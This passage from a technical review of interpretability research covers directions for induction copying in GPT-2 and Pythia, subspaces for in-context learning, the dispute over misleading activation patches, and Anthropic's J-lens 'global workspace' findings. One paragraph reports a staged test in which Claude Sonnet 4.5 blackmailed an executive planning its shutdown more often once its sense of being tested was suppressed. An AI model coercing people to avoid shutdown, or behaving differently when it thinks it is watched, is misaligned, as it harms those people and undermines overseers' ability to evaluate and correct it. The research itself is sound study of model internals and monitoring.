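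Wang then used knowledge of the task to choose among the candidates. Induction depends on the order of tokens, so it needs information about position. Wang scored each candidate by its coupling to the model's representation of position, divided by its coupling to the token embeddings, and chose the two with the highest scores. GPT-2 has a learned vector for each position, so this step needs only the weights. The Pythia models have no such vectors, so Wang ran sequences of random tokens through them and averaged the middle-layer stream at each position, which leaves mostly positional information. The choice of directions in Pythia therefore also depends on activations.

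Neither step works as well alone. In Pythia-160m, deleting the two directions with the largest eigenvalues removed 46% of induction, while deleting the two that Wang selected removed 95.8%. Deleting the top two principal directions of the positional vectors themselves removed 2–32% in four of the six models, but worked about as well as Wang's method in Pythia-2.8B.

### How much of the damage is specific to copying

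Wang deleted the two directions from the stream at the input to every layer and before the output matrix. The test was again to copy a repeated block of random tokens. In the table, the first number is the share of induction lost, and the second is the rise in loss on ordinary text, in nats.

| Model | Reader-writer PCA | Activation PCA | Random pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 92.3%, +1.6 | 87.4%, +7.0 | 0.2%, +0.1 |
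| GPT-2 medium | 82.5%, +3.4 | 88.5%, +7.7 | 1.3%, +0.1 |
| GPT-2 large | 81.8%, +1.3 | 86.6%, +3.4 | 0.1%, +0.0 |
| Pythia-160m | 95.8%, +8.1 | 42.0%, +3.8 | 3.0%, +0.2 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 85.9%, +9.7 | 78.0%, +7.2 | 0.2%, +0.0 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 89.5%, +8.6 | 84.5%, +8.2 | 0.2%, +0.0 |

Deleting the two directions Wang found with reader-writer PCA removed between 82% and 96% of induction, but deleting the top two principal components of the activations removed 78% or more in every model except Pythia-160m. In GPT-2 medium and large, the principal components removed slightly more than Wang's directions. The advantage of reader-writer PCA in the GPT-2 models was that it harmed performance on ordinary text much less.

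The losses on the two blocks of random tokens support this. In GPT-2 small, Wang's deletion barely changed the loss on the first block, from 12.56 to 12.84 nats, but raised the loss on the repeated block from 0.25 to 11.89. The model predicted unfamiliar tokens about as well as before but stopped benefiting from the repeat. Deleting the principal components raised the first-block loss to 18.40, a sign of general damage. GPT-2 large showed the same contrast.

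Even in GPT-2 small, the two directions affect more than copying. Deleting them raised the loss on ordinary text about three times as much as disabling the community of 30 heads, which raised it by 0.51 nats and removed slightly more induction.

The Pythia results are much weaker evidence. Guessing at random among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8 nats, so an increase of 8 to 10 nats would leave a model that started at 2 or 3 nats no better than guessing. A model that can hardly predict text can't be expected to copy either. In all three Pythia models, deleting the principal components of the activations hurt prediction of ordinary text less than deleting Wang's directions did.

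The deletion sets the stream to zero along the two directions, so some of the harm may come from removing a constant that later layers rely on. Replacing the values along those directions with their averages, as Wang did when disabling heads, would show how much of the harm comes from losing information about the text.

Wang left out a seventh model, GPT-Neo-125M, because deleting random pairs of directions already removed 60–98% of its induction. This is probably because a single dimension holds 43% of the variance in the model's stream. Suppose one coordinate has a value of 1,000. A random direction in a 768-dimensional stream typically overlaps with it by about 0.036, so deleting that direction subtracts a vector of length about 36, nearly all of which lies outside the large coordinate. Components that do not read the large coordinate then receive a disturbance that would never normally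 reach them.

This could also have affected Pythia-6.9B, where Wang's plane contains a direction only about 33 degrees from the plane of the two largest coordinates. Excluding GPT-Neo was reasonable because no result there could be distinguished from chance, but it means the method gave a usable test in six of the seven models.

There is still a good case that copying in GPT-2 small and GPT-2 large depends on two particular directions. Other directions probably carry the identities of the copied tokens, because Wang selected these two for having little to do with token identity. The deletions don't show that the two directions are sufficient for copying. Showing that would take a patching experiment.

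### About 70 dimensions for tasks given by example

A language model can infer a task from examples in its prompt. After several pairs of countries and capitals, for instance, it answers the next country with its capital. In *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning*, Tang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) used patching to measure how many dimensions of Llama-3-8B's residual stream this takes. They started from a result about ridge regression. If a family of tasks varies along only r directions of the input, the main part of the estimation error depends on r and not on the input's full width. The proof doesn't cover transformers, so they tested the idea experimentally.

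Tang and colleagues used prompts that each had 12 examples of one of 34 relations, such as country to capital. A corrupted version of each prompt kept the format but broke the relation, for example by shuffling the answers. They first replaced the entire stream at the final query token in the corrupted run with its value from the clean run. This had almost no effect in layers 0 to 14 and a large effect after layer 21. They chose layer 30, the second-to-last, for the main tests.

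To find the subspace, they computed the covariance between the activations at that layer and a matrix of target values, then kept the directions that accounted for 98% of the sum of its squared singular values. The subspace had 68 to 73 of the 4,096 dimensions. The table gives the model's accuracy when they patched different parts of the stream, and the share of the gap between the corrupted and clean prompts that each patch closed.

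| Part of the stream patched | Dimensions | Accuracy | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40.0% | 0% |
| Learned subspace | 73 | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| Complement | 4,023 | 40.0% | 0% |
| Whole stream | 4,096 | 65.5% | 98.1% |

The result for the complement is more informative than a comparison with random directions. If the stream had held another usable copy of the information, patching the other 4,023 dimensions should have raised the accuracy at least slightly.

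In another experiment, Tang and colleagues took an entity that appears in two relations and patched from a prompt about one relation into a prompt about the other. Patching the learned subspace switched the answer to the first prompt's relation in 58.8% of cases. The rate was 2.3% for a random subspace of the same size and 3.3% for a subspace from an unrelated task, close to the 2.5% without any patch. They report similar patterns in Qwen2.5-7B and in a word-translation task.

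It is less clear that the subspace carries the task. The model may already have computed the answer by the second-to-last layer, and the clean and corrupted prompts ended with the same query, so patching could have copied the answer "Paris" from one run to the other instead of the rule "name the capital". The size of the subspace makes this more plausible. If the target matrix had encoded only which of the 34 relations each prompt used, the covariance could have had at most 34 nonzero singular values. Reaching 98% took about 70, so the targets must have contained more detailed information, possibly about the answers.

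Patching between different queries would help to show whether the subspace carries the rule or the answer. Suppose the clean prompt asks about France and the corrupted one about Spain. The patched model should answer "Madrid" if the subspace carries the rule and "Paris" if it carries the answer.

The count of about 70 also depends on the 98% threshold. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* reports that patching a subspace shared by several layers worked better than patching random subspaces of equal size, but the effect kept growing with more dimensions.

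The result also doesn't mean that the rest of the stream is unused. When Wang, Ge and colleagues tested a middle layer of the closely related Llama 3.1 8B, they found that predicting ordinary text took nearly all of the dimensions. Tang and colleagues measured one kind of answer near the end of the model, and they say their findings don't imply that the whole circuit is low-dimensional.

### Dividing the whole stream without labels

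DAS and the method from Tang and colleagues both require the researcher to decide in advance what to look for. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2026) introduces neighbour distance minimisation (NDM), which divides the entire stream into perpendicular subspaces using only its activations.

The method relies on the fact that superposition works best for features that never occur together, such as "the" and "under" as the previous token. A model can store all the possible previous tokens in the same few dimensions, but the topic of the text varies independently of them and needs its own dimensions. Huang and Hahn trained a toy network to store 40 features in 12 dimensions. The features came in two groups of 20, with at most one feature in each group active at a time. The network stored each group in its own five-dimensional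 subspace, and the two subspaces were perpendicular.

To find such subspaces in a real model, NDM learns a rotation of the stream and cuts the rotated coordinates into blocks. It learns the rotation by minimising the distance between each activation and its nearest neighbour within every block. Suppose x and y can each take ten values, and the data contain all 100 combinations. Along x alone, the points fall on ten values, so every point has neighbours at distance zero. Along a direction that mixes x and y, the points generally fall on 100 different values, with gaps between them. Minimising the distances therefore separates x from y. NDM begins with small blocks and merges any two that still share a lot of information.

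Huang and Hahn tested the result on five pieces of information that earlier studies had located in GPT-2 small, such as the previous token. They patched one subspace at a time and used the Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, to measure how concentrated the effect was in a few subspaces. A value of 0 means all subspaces had the same effect, and values near 1 mean one had nearly all of it. NDM averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for the best alternative and 0.21 for random subspaces. The comparison somewhat favours NDM, because the reported results use its best settings and the alternatives had to use NDM's block sizes.

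They also applied the method to Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose stream has 1,536 dimensions. In each prompt, they contradicted a fact the model had learned, such as by stating that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and then asked for the field of the prize. The model could copy "Literature" from the prompt or recall "Physics" from training. Replacing both mentions of Planck with an invented name left the model no fact to recall, while replacing only the first meant that the false statement was no longer about Planck.

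Patching a 256-dimensional subspace from prompts with two invented names made the model give the copied answer every time. Patching the same subspace from prompts with only the first name replaced didn't change how often it recalled the fact. A separate 64-dimensional subspace affected only copying. The two sources of knowledge therefore seem to use different parts of the stream at that layer.

These subspaces are much larger than the one or two directions in the GPT-2 experiments, but NDM starts with blocks of at least 32 dimensions, so it couldn't have found anything smaller. Because NDM divides up the stream's full width, it can't show that most of the stream is unused. The results so far suggest that the stream has many parallel channels, but several of the smaller subspaces had no clear interpretation.

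### When a patch activates an unused path

Makelov and colleagues found that patching a subspace can have the intended effect even when the model doesn't normally use that subspace. For a two-dimensional example, let u be a coordinate that differs between texts A and B but has no effect on the output, and let w be a coordinate that is always zero but would change the output if it weren't. They call u disconnected and w dormant. Suppose A produces (u, w) = (2, 0) and B produces (−2, 0).

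Patching u from A into B gives (2, 0), which has no effect because nothing reads u. Patching w changes nothing, because both texts have zero there. But consider the diagonal direction, (1, 1)/√2. The difference between A and B along it is 4/√2, and adding that multiple of the direction to B gives

(−2, 0) + (2, 2) = (0, 2)

The output changes because w has risen from 0 to 2. The patch wrote part of the difference in u, which doesn't affect the output, into w, which the model normally doesn't use. Someone who saw only the output would conclude that the diagonal direction carries the information. Replacing both coordinates gives (2, 0) and leaves the output unchanged, which would have shown that this conclusion is wrong.

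An MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes to only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 directions of neuron activity are disconnected. Makelov and colleagues ran DAS on the neurons of an MLP between the inhibition heads and the mover heads, which earlier work had found did not contribute significantly to the task. DAS learned a direction with a disconnected part and a part that the MLP's output matrix reads.

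| What the researchers patched | Reduction in preference, MLP | Reduction in preference, stream |
|---|---|---|
| DAS direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that later weights read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| All dimensions | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, most of the effect disappeared without the disconnected part, and replacing all the neuron activity slightly strengthened the correct answer. In the stream, all three interventions had similar effects. There, the "read" part was whatever the three main mover heads could use in their queries, since no direction was disconnected from all the later heads. Makelov and colleagues consider the stream less prone to the problem because every earlier component's contribution at that position passes through it, so no signal can skip the patched location.

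They even found an effective direction in the MLP after replacing its weights with random matrices, which suggests that the effect doesn't depend on what the MLP has learned. Using 100 dimensions instead of one made the problem slightly worse. They found the same pattern for factual recall in the larger GPT-2 XL. Patching a single direction in an MLP could make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but replacing all of the MLP's activity had almost no effect.

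### The dispute over misleading patches

Wu, Geiger and colleagues, some of whom helped develop DAS, accept in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024) that such directions exist but reject the word "illusion". They argue that a direction the model really uses will often have a disconnected part too, because nothing restricts activations to vary only along the directions that later weights read. A disconnected part therefore does not prove that a direction is misleading.

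Wu and colleagues' main example is a small network built by Makelov and colleagues. It turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs twice the second plus the third, which equals x. The third value carries the signal. Wu and colleagues took this direction, removed its disconnected part and patched what was left from a run on input 5 into a run on input 1. This should have raised the output from 1 to 5, but it reached only 1.8, which is 20% of the expected increase. They concluded that the test rejects even a correct direction.

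That figure comes from the length of the vector. The formula for patching assumes a unit vector, but the remaining part, (0, 0.4, 0.2), has a squared length of 0.2, which scales the effect down to 20%. Rescaling it to length 1 raises the output to 5, the full effect. This removes Wu and colleagues' objection, although they say in a footnote that rescaling would strengthen it.

Rescaling doesn't show that the test works either. The network reads only one combination of its hidden values, so the misleading direction has the same "read" part as the correct one and also passes. The example is too small to show whether the test can distinguish them. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating the hidden values would swap the two directions' roles, so calling one of them correct is a matter of convention in that network.

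Wu and colleagues also object that the effect in GPT-2 is small. Patching the MLP direction switched only 4.2% of answers, whereas they cite a success rate of around 85% in their own work with another model. They regard 4.2% as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that one component rarely decides an answer alone. The correct name normally leads by about 3.5 in the model's scores, and patching reduces that lead by 46.7%, which still leaves it ahead by 1.9. Both interpretations fit the data. The low switching rate is a good reason not to attach much importance to the direction, but it doesn't explain why the effect depends so heavily on activity that the rest of the model doesn't use.

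Later studies have mostly treated the problem as a reason for better controls. Tang and colleagues cite it as the reason for theirs. In their experiment, replacing the whole stream worked even better than patching the subspace, so their result doesn't show the pattern seen in the MLP. They also chose their directions from covariances rather than by searching for the largest effect, and NDM likewise chooses its subspaces without using the effect of a patch. The evidence supports using DAS on the residual stream with these checks. But if replacing the whole MLP activation does nothing, a one-dimensional patch inside that MLP is poor evidence of a one-dimensional channel.

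## A small set of concepts shared across the middle layers

The subspaces in the patching and deletion experiments mostly served one task each, such as choosing between two names or copying repeated text. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) argues that many different computations in Anthropic's Claude models use the same small part of each middle-layer activation, which holds the concepts the model is currently reasoning with. The term "global workspace" comes from a neuroscience theory that the brain's specialised systems share selected information through a channel of limited capacity. Such a channel would be a bottleneck, but it would limit the number of concepts active at once rather than the number of directions.

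### Building the J-lens

The J-lens turns a middle-layer activation into a ranked list of tokens. It takes three steps:

1. Run the model on a text and compute the Jacobian of the final-layer stream with respect to the stream at layer ℓ. The final-layer position t′ can be the same as the middle-layer position t or any later one.
2. Average these Jacobians over both positions and over 1,000 texts similar to the training data. The result is one matrix per layer, J_ℓ.
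3. Multiply an activation by J_ℓ, normalise the result, and apply the unembedding matrix W_U, which turns a final state into a score for every token.

In symbols,

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

scores = W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)

These Jacobians include paths through attention to later positions, which were absent from Fernando and Guitchounts's single-token setting. An older method, the logit lens, applies the unembedding directly to the activation, as if every layer used the same coordinates.

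An example with a two-coordinate stream shows how the logit lens and the J-lens differ. Suppose the unembedding reads the score for "web" from the first coordinate and the score for "spider" from the second. Suppose also that the remaining layers, on average, double the first coordinate and then swap the two. For the middle-layer activation (3, 1), the logit lens gives "web" a score of 3 and "spider" a score of 1. The J-lens first applies the average effect of the remaining layers, which converts the activation to (1, 6), so "web" scores 1 and "spider" scores 6, ignoring normalisation.

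The averaging is meant to separate a general tendency to say a word from an activation's effect in one text. An averaged Jacobian can differ greatly from the individual ones, so a high score doesn't show that the activation makes the word more likely in a particular text.

### From token directions to the J-space

Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a direction in the middle-layer stream that corresponds to one token. In the example, the row for "spider" is (2, 0). The vocabulary has more tokens than the stream has dimensions, so these token directions can span the whole stream, and there are many ways to write any activation as a combination of them.

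Gurnee and colleagues therefore restrict the combinations. The J-space is the set of all sums of at most k token directions with non-negative weights, where k is usually 25 or less. An activation's J-space component is the closest vector in that set, which they approximate with an algorithm that adds token directions one by one.

Despite its name, the J-space is not a subspace, because the sum of two of its members can lie outside it. Suppose three token directions lie in a plane at 0, 120 and 240 degrees, and k is 1. The J-space then consists of three rays. Adding unit vectors at 0 and 120 degrees gives a vector at 60 degrees, which lies on none of the rays. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and k = 25, there would be nearly 10^100 possible sets of active directions.

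So the J-space can be narrow for any one activation and still reach almost every dimension across texts. Gurnee and colleagues found that the token directions lie mostly in a small subspace in early layers, but span most of the stream from about a third of the way through the model. This describes which directions are available, not how often text activates them. Still, removing a few fixed directions, as Wang did for copying in GPT-2, would not delete the J-space.

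### How much it holds, and in which layers

To estimate how many token directions are active, Gurnee and colleagues added directions to a reconstruction of the activation until the next one helped no more than a direction chosen from an equally large random set. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the median was about 25 directions. These explained at most 10% of the variance beyond what the random set explained. The comparison is necessary because choosing from a large set improves the reconstruction even when the directions are meaningless. In a stream of 4,096 dimensions, the best 25 of 100,000 random directions would explain about 8% of a random vector's variance.

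The number of active directions, 25, is not the number of separate ideas. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them appeared near the top of the J-lens readout at any given point in the list across all the middle layers combined, and only one or two at a single layer. With a list of animals, nearly all 80 words appeared once the model had read the first few, including animals it hadn't read yet. When the list switched to another category, the animals disappeared within a few words.

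In their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who developed the workspace theory, say the figure of 25 is probably inflated. They note that several tokens often describe one object or scene, and suggest treating the contents as a single state of mind. They put human working memory at three or four items. The comparison is loose because Claude's limit applies separately at each token position. Attention can retrieve what the model computed at earlier positions, so a long text gives later layers access to many such sets of concepts.

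The J-space seemed to act as a workspace only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model. Earlier readouts were mostly noise, and later ones showed the next token. Within this range, the same concept often stayed at the top of the readout across neighbouring positions.

Gurnee and colleagues found a change at the same depth in an experiment that didn't depend on the lens. They replaced a country's embedding with a weighted mixture of two countries' embeddings. As they shifted the mixture from one country to the other, the activation in early layers moved smoothly between them. From about 38% of the way through the layers, it stayed close to one country and then switched abruptly to the other.

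Gurnee and colleagues compared these layers by the pattern of similarities among each layer's token directions, which changed little across the range. The layers therefore share an arrangement of concepts, but they may not share the directions themselves. Each layer has its own averaged Jacobian, and rotating all of a layer's directions together would leave the pattern unchanged.

### Swapping one concept for another

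Swaps test whether the model uses what the lens reads. Gurnee and colleagues measured an activation's coordinates along two token directions, exchanged the two coordinates, and left everything outside the plane of those directions unchanged. For example, if the directions are perpendicular and the activation's coordinates are 3 along "spider" and 0 along "ant", the swap changes them to 0 along "spider" and 3 along "ant".

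Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Sonnet 4.5 normally answers 8. Swapping the "spider" direction for the "ant" direction changed its answer to 6. On 50 prompts that each depended on an unstated concept, swapping that concept for a random alternative produced the matching answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect at earlier layers than swapping the answer did. This suggests that the model used the concept to compute the answer, and is evidence against the possibility that the swap worked only because the "spider" direction already contained part of the answer "8".

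In a shared workspace, different computations must also use the same direction for a concept. The evidence that they do is good for some concepts and weak for others. Swapping France for China changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. But across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps produced the right new answer. Doubling the strength of the swaps raised this to 101. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words, whose directions were only weakly active before the swap.

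Gurnee and colleagues also compared the J-space with the rest of the activation. Without using the lens, they built a vector for each unstated concept by averaging activations over prompts that implied it and subtracting the average for all the concepts. The J-space component accounted for about 10–15% of this vector's variance. The table shows how often the answer followed a swap on 90 prompts.

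| What the researchers swapped | Answer followed the swap |
|---|---|
| Token directions | 60% |
| J-space component of the concept vector | 61% |
| Remainder of the concept vector | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space coordinates held at their original values | 6% |

The last row comes closest to showing a bottleneck, because it suggests that the remainder affects the answer mainly by changing the J-space in later layers. But holding the J-space coordinates at their original values also supplies the original concept at every layer. If the J-space encodes "spider" and the remainder encodes "ant", the answer may follow the J-space even though the remainder has some influence of its own. Holding the coordinates at an average value would avoid this conflict.

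In a similar experiment, the model silently chose an item from a category and then named it. Swapping the J-space components put the new item among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainders did so in 5%. Gurnee and colleagues scaled both changes to the same size, although the remainder is normally almost four times as long. The result therefore compares their effects per unit of length, not how much each contributes in an unmodified run.

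### Routes that bypass the J-space

Some tasks didn't depend on the J-space even when they needed the same information. When researchers swapped Spanish for French in the J-space, the model said a Spanish passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language. But it still continued the passage in Spanish when asked to. "Spanish" was equally prominent in the readout for both kinds of task, so its presence there doesn't show that the model is using it.

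This swap covered only the question's tokens, so the model could still have identified the language from the unmodified passage. A second experiment, on line lengths, made the swap at every position. When the model had to state how many characters a line contained, changing counts in the forties to counts in the sixties changed its answer. The same swap had no effect on where the model broke lines as it continued the text. But during this task the readout contained no number words, so there was almost nothing to swap. The missing number words are more informative than the failed swap, because the model evidently represented the line length in some other form.

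Gurnee and colleagues then deleted the ten most active token directions at every position, over narrower and wider ranges of layers. They kept the directions for the unmodified model's ten most likely next tokens, to avoid simply blocking the output. Deletion over the widest range reduced accuracy on the questions with an unstated concept to nearly zero, but most predictions on ordinary text changed much less.

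Even this deletion barely affected performance on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification, grammar judgements, finding the odd one out, or extracting answers from a passage. Scores for translation, summarization, analogies, trivia, sonnet writing and decoding a simple cipher fell below those of an unmodified Haiku 4.5. Scores for grade-school arithmetic fell much less when the model could write out its steps.

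Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the J-space supports flexible reasoning, while more automatic processing can do without it. A simpler explanation is that deleting directions that make words more likely could hurt the model's ability to produce words in general, even if the deletion spares the immediate next tokens. Most of the impaired tasks required the model to produce new words, whereas in the tasks it could still do, the answer was one of a few options or already appeared in the text. The model could also still continue ordinary text and write out arithmetic, which counts against this explanation. Testing the same questions with and without answer options would distinguish the two explanations more clearly.

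Dehaene and Naccache proposed another test, in which a model has to retain information over a delay. The first word of a sequence determines the last, with a varying number of distracting words in between. In their preliminary results, deleting J-space contents impaired prediction of the last word across longer gaps but not when the two words were adjacent.

Other routes limit what a developer can learn by monitoring the J-space. In a staged scenario, Sonnet 4.5 could blackmail an executive who planned to shut it down. Deleting directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional" reduced how often the model said it was being tested from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from none to 13 in 180 runs. A few dozen directions can therefore strongly affect behaviour. But Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that all harmful planning must appear in the J-space, because a well-practised behaviour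 might bypass it.

### Components that read and write the token directions

Many computations can share the J-space only if many components can use it. Gurnee and colleagues passed unit vectors through the next layer's MLP and measured the size of the output. In the middle layers, token directions produced outputs up to about ten times as large as random directions did. The directions that the previous layer's neurons write to produced outputs of about the same size as random directions did.

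Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a research summary, reports that in some parts of the network, about a hundred times as many components were positioned to read from or write to a J-space pattern as to an ordinary one.

Some attention heads also copy token directions from one position to later ones with unusual strength and accuracy. Gurnee and colleagues disabled the top 1% of heads by this measure. At the most affected layers, 67% of the top 25 tokens in the readout remained, compared with 86% when they disabled random heads from the same layers. The model's next-token prediction changed at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. The effect was much larger when the researchers added a concept's direction to the activations and asked the model whether it had noticed an inserted thought. It named the concept 9% of the time, down from 54%.

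Dehaene and Naccache see a parallel between these broad connections and the broadcasting they expect from a workspace in the brain. They point out that their theory assigns this role to specialised neurons with long-range connections, while Claude's concepts are overlapping directions in the same units that carry everything else. The brain also sustains its broadcasts through feedback loops, which a transformer lacks within a single pass through its layers.

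The high MLP response is weaker evidence for broadcasting than it appears, because the J-lens selects directions with large effects on later layers, and that selection alone would produce part of the response. A better comparison would use directions that have equally large average effects on the final state but don't correspond to particular tokens. The attention-head experiment is more persuasive, since disabling the heads changed what the model could report.

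### Which directions survive the averaging

Averaging across texts favours directions that have similar effects in all of them. Because the J-lens also averages over later positions, the theory by Ostrow and colleagues includes a third factor, which is how steady an effect is from one position to the next. For a unit change along a direction v, the size of the averaged response is

‖J_ℓ v‖ = average size × steadiness across positions × consistency across texts

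The last two lie between 0 and 1. Suppose a change along direction A raises some final-layer coordinate by 2 at every later position in every text, so its averaged response is 2. A change along direction B has a larger effect, but the effect alternates between +6 and −6 from one position to the next, so its averaged response is 0.

Each token direction is a weighted sum of the averaged Jacobian's input directions. Each weight depends on the input direction's gain and on how well its output matches the token's unembedding vector. The J-space therefore favors large, consistent effects, as the lens does.

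Ostrow and colleagues tested the theory on small transformers trained to predict sequences that depended on three hidden variables. In one test, the variables differed in how long they tended to persist. In another, they differed in how fast they rotated through their possible values. The lens ranked the variables in the predicted order in nearly every case, and the theory also predicted roughly when two variables would swap places in the ranking. These models had only two layers and a width of 128, so the tests provide little evidence about how well the theory's simplifying assumptions fit large language models.

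The theory explains several of the findings in Claude. When Sonnet 4.5 was told to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence, the readout included "orange". A topic that the model continues to represent affects many positions in the same way, so it survives the averaging. Syntactic details change from word to word and tend to cancel out, which fits Gurnee and colleagues' finding that features outside the J-space are mostly about syntax and bookkeeping.

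The division between the J-space and everything else could partly come from the lens. A model might reason with concepts whose effects depend on the context, and the lens's averaging would hide those concepts. Ostrow and colleagues propose variants of the lens that select effects alternating at a chosen rate. Swapping the directions those variants find would show whether reasoning also depends on less steady signals.

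The J-space holds at most 10% of the variance in Claude's activations, an empirical finding that the theory doesn't predict. As in the three-coordinate stream, a direction's effect doesn't determine how much the activations vary along it. Ostrow and colleagues prove that the directions the lens favours can hold almost none of the variance or almost all of it without any change in the averaged Jacobian's singular values.

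### The lens as a regression, and tests on open models

*Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) connects the J-lens to the regressions between layers. If activations followed a normal distribution, the averaged Jacobian would equal the coefficient matrix of an ordinary regression predicting the average present and future final-layer state from the middle-layer activation.

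Ostrow and colleagues object that real activations are far from normal, with a few extremely large values. Without normality, the average derivative and the regression slope can differ substantially, even with one variable. Suppose the output is x³. If x is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, the average derivative and the regression slope are both 3. If x is either −1 or 1 with equal probability, the average derivative is still 3, but the slope is 1.

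Yan and colleagues found that, in the open model Qwen3-8B, treating the later layers as linear and assuming a normal distribution both caused the largest errors in the early layers. This could explain why the lens produces mostly noise there. If so, the workspace in Claude might appear to start where it does partly because the lens begins to work there, although the experiment with mixed countries suggests that something in the model also changes at that point.

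A small share of position pairs accounts for most of the total squared size of the Jacobians. Many of these pairs link a position to itself or to one nearby, and others involve a few positions with unusually wide influence. Building the lens from only the strongest 20% of pairs made it better at finding unstated concepts. Across six kinds of task, such a concept appeared among the top ten tokens at an average of 22.1 combinations of layer and position, up from 18.7 with all pairs. Using only the top 1% reduced the average to 16.5, so some pairs outside the top 1% also contain useful information.

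*J-Space* (2026), a community article on Hugging Face, reproduces the spider readout in Gemma 3 4B, an open model with 34 layers. "Spiders" ranked first in layers 22 to 24, and words such as "legs" and "claws" followed in layer 25. With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26. Anthropic has released code for the method and supports an online demonstration on open models.

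These results suggest that the readouts are not unique to Claude. As the Spanish passage demonstrated, readouts alone can't show that different computations share the concepts. That claim depends on the swaps and deletions, which researchers outside Anthropic can't repeat on Claude itself because its weights aren't public.

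## Measuring the flow in bits instead of dimensions

The number of bits a channel can carry depends on how finely a later component can distinguish values along each direction, not just on the number of directions. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Noise limits how finely values can be distinguished, but an ordinary transformer adds no noise to its activations, so it has no obvious capacity in bits. One way to address this is to train a model with noise in every attention head and a penalty on the information that still gets through.

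### One precise direction or many noisy ones

Suppose a sender transmits a number x and the receiver gets x plus normally distributed noise. This is called a Gaussian channel. If x has variance P and the noise has variance σ², the most information each transmission can carry is the capacity

C = ½ log₂(1 + P/σ²) bits

P/σ² is the signal-to-noise ratio. MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes *Channels with input constraints. Gaussian channels* explain the formula by packing spheres. After n transmissions, the received numbers form a point in n dimensions, which almost always lies within √(n(P + σ²)) of the origin. Noise moves each transmitted point by about √(nσ²), so the receiver can tell messages apart if spheres of that radius around the transmitted points don't overlap. Dividing the volume of the large sphere by the volume of a small one shows that about (1 + P/σ²)^(n/2) small spheres fit.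 Taking the logarithm of this number and dividing by n gives C.

The capacities of several directions with independent noise add up, so very different channels can carry the same 10 bits.

| Directions | Signal's standard deviation, relative to the noise | Bits per direction | Total bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,024 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 1.73 | 1 | 10 |
| 100 | 0.39 | 0.1 | 10 |

When the total variance of the signal is fixed, spreading it over more directions increases the capacity. With a noise variance of 1 in every direction, a signal variance of 1,000 gives 5.0 bits along a single direction but 33.3 bits when divided equally among ten, provided the ten values are independent. Writing the same value to ten coordinates uses only one direction, the diagonal, so the capacity stays at 5.0 bits.

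The best code may leave the noisiest directions unused. If three directions have noise variances of 1, 2 and 10 and the total signal variance is 3, the best code gives them signal variances of 2, 1 and 0. A channel can therefore have few active dimensions because the others are too noisy to be worth using.

### Why an ordinary transformer has no fixed capacity

As the noise variance approaches zero, the capacity of even a single direction grows without limit. One exact number could store a whole book in its binary digits. A later layer couldn't realistically read such a code, since the thirtieth binary digit changes the number by only about a billionth, but the mathematical definition of information doesn't depend on how hard a code is to read.

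Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) explain in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* how mutual information behaves in networks without noise whose activation functions always increase, such as tanh. The mutual information between the input and a layer, which is how much the layer's activations reveal about the input, is infinite if the input is continuous. If the input comes from a finite set, the mutual information equals the input's entropy for almost any weights, because different inputs then produce different activations. According to *Convergence of Smoothed Empirical Measures with Applications to Entropy Estimation* (2019), this holds even for a layer with a single neuron, so a layer can be extremely narrow without losing any information in this sense.

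Some earlier studies reported that layers lose information about the input during training. They divided each neuron's output into bins and treated all values in a bin as equal. Goldfeld and colleagues repeated the calculation with smaller bins for a data set of 4,096 inputs. The estimate approached 12 bits, the entropy of the data set, and no longer changed during training. The earlier estimates had dropped because activations for inputs of the same class clustered closely enough during training to share bins.

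Getting a finite and meaningful number of bits requires choosing a precision. The number format sets an upper limit. If each of the 768 coordinates in GPT-2 small's stream is a 16-bit number, the stream at one position can hold at most 12,288 bits. Added noise can set a more realistic limit. Goldfeld and colleagues trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits with normally distributed noise in every hidden neuron. The networks made about 50 errors on the validation images both without noise and with a noise standard deviation of 0.1, so their accuracy evidently didn't depend on finer distinctions than that. The errors rose to 86 at a standard deviation of 0.2 and to about 2,200 at 0.5.

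### A cost on everything attention writes

Murphy (2026), in *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, applied this idea to the vision transformer, which cuts an image into square patches and gives each patch its own residual stream. Because only attention moves information between patches, Murphy put a variational information bottleneck, a small noisy channel with a measured cost, after each of the 36 attention heads in ViT-Tiny, a model with 12 layers and a width of 192. For each patch, the bottleneck works in four steps:

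1. A small encoder network turns the head's output into a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each of several new numbers.
2. The model draws each number at random from the normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation.
3. A decoder network turns the random numbers back into a vector of the original size.
4. The model projects this vector into the patch's residual stream as usual.

The cost of each random number is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between its distribution and a standard normal distribution:

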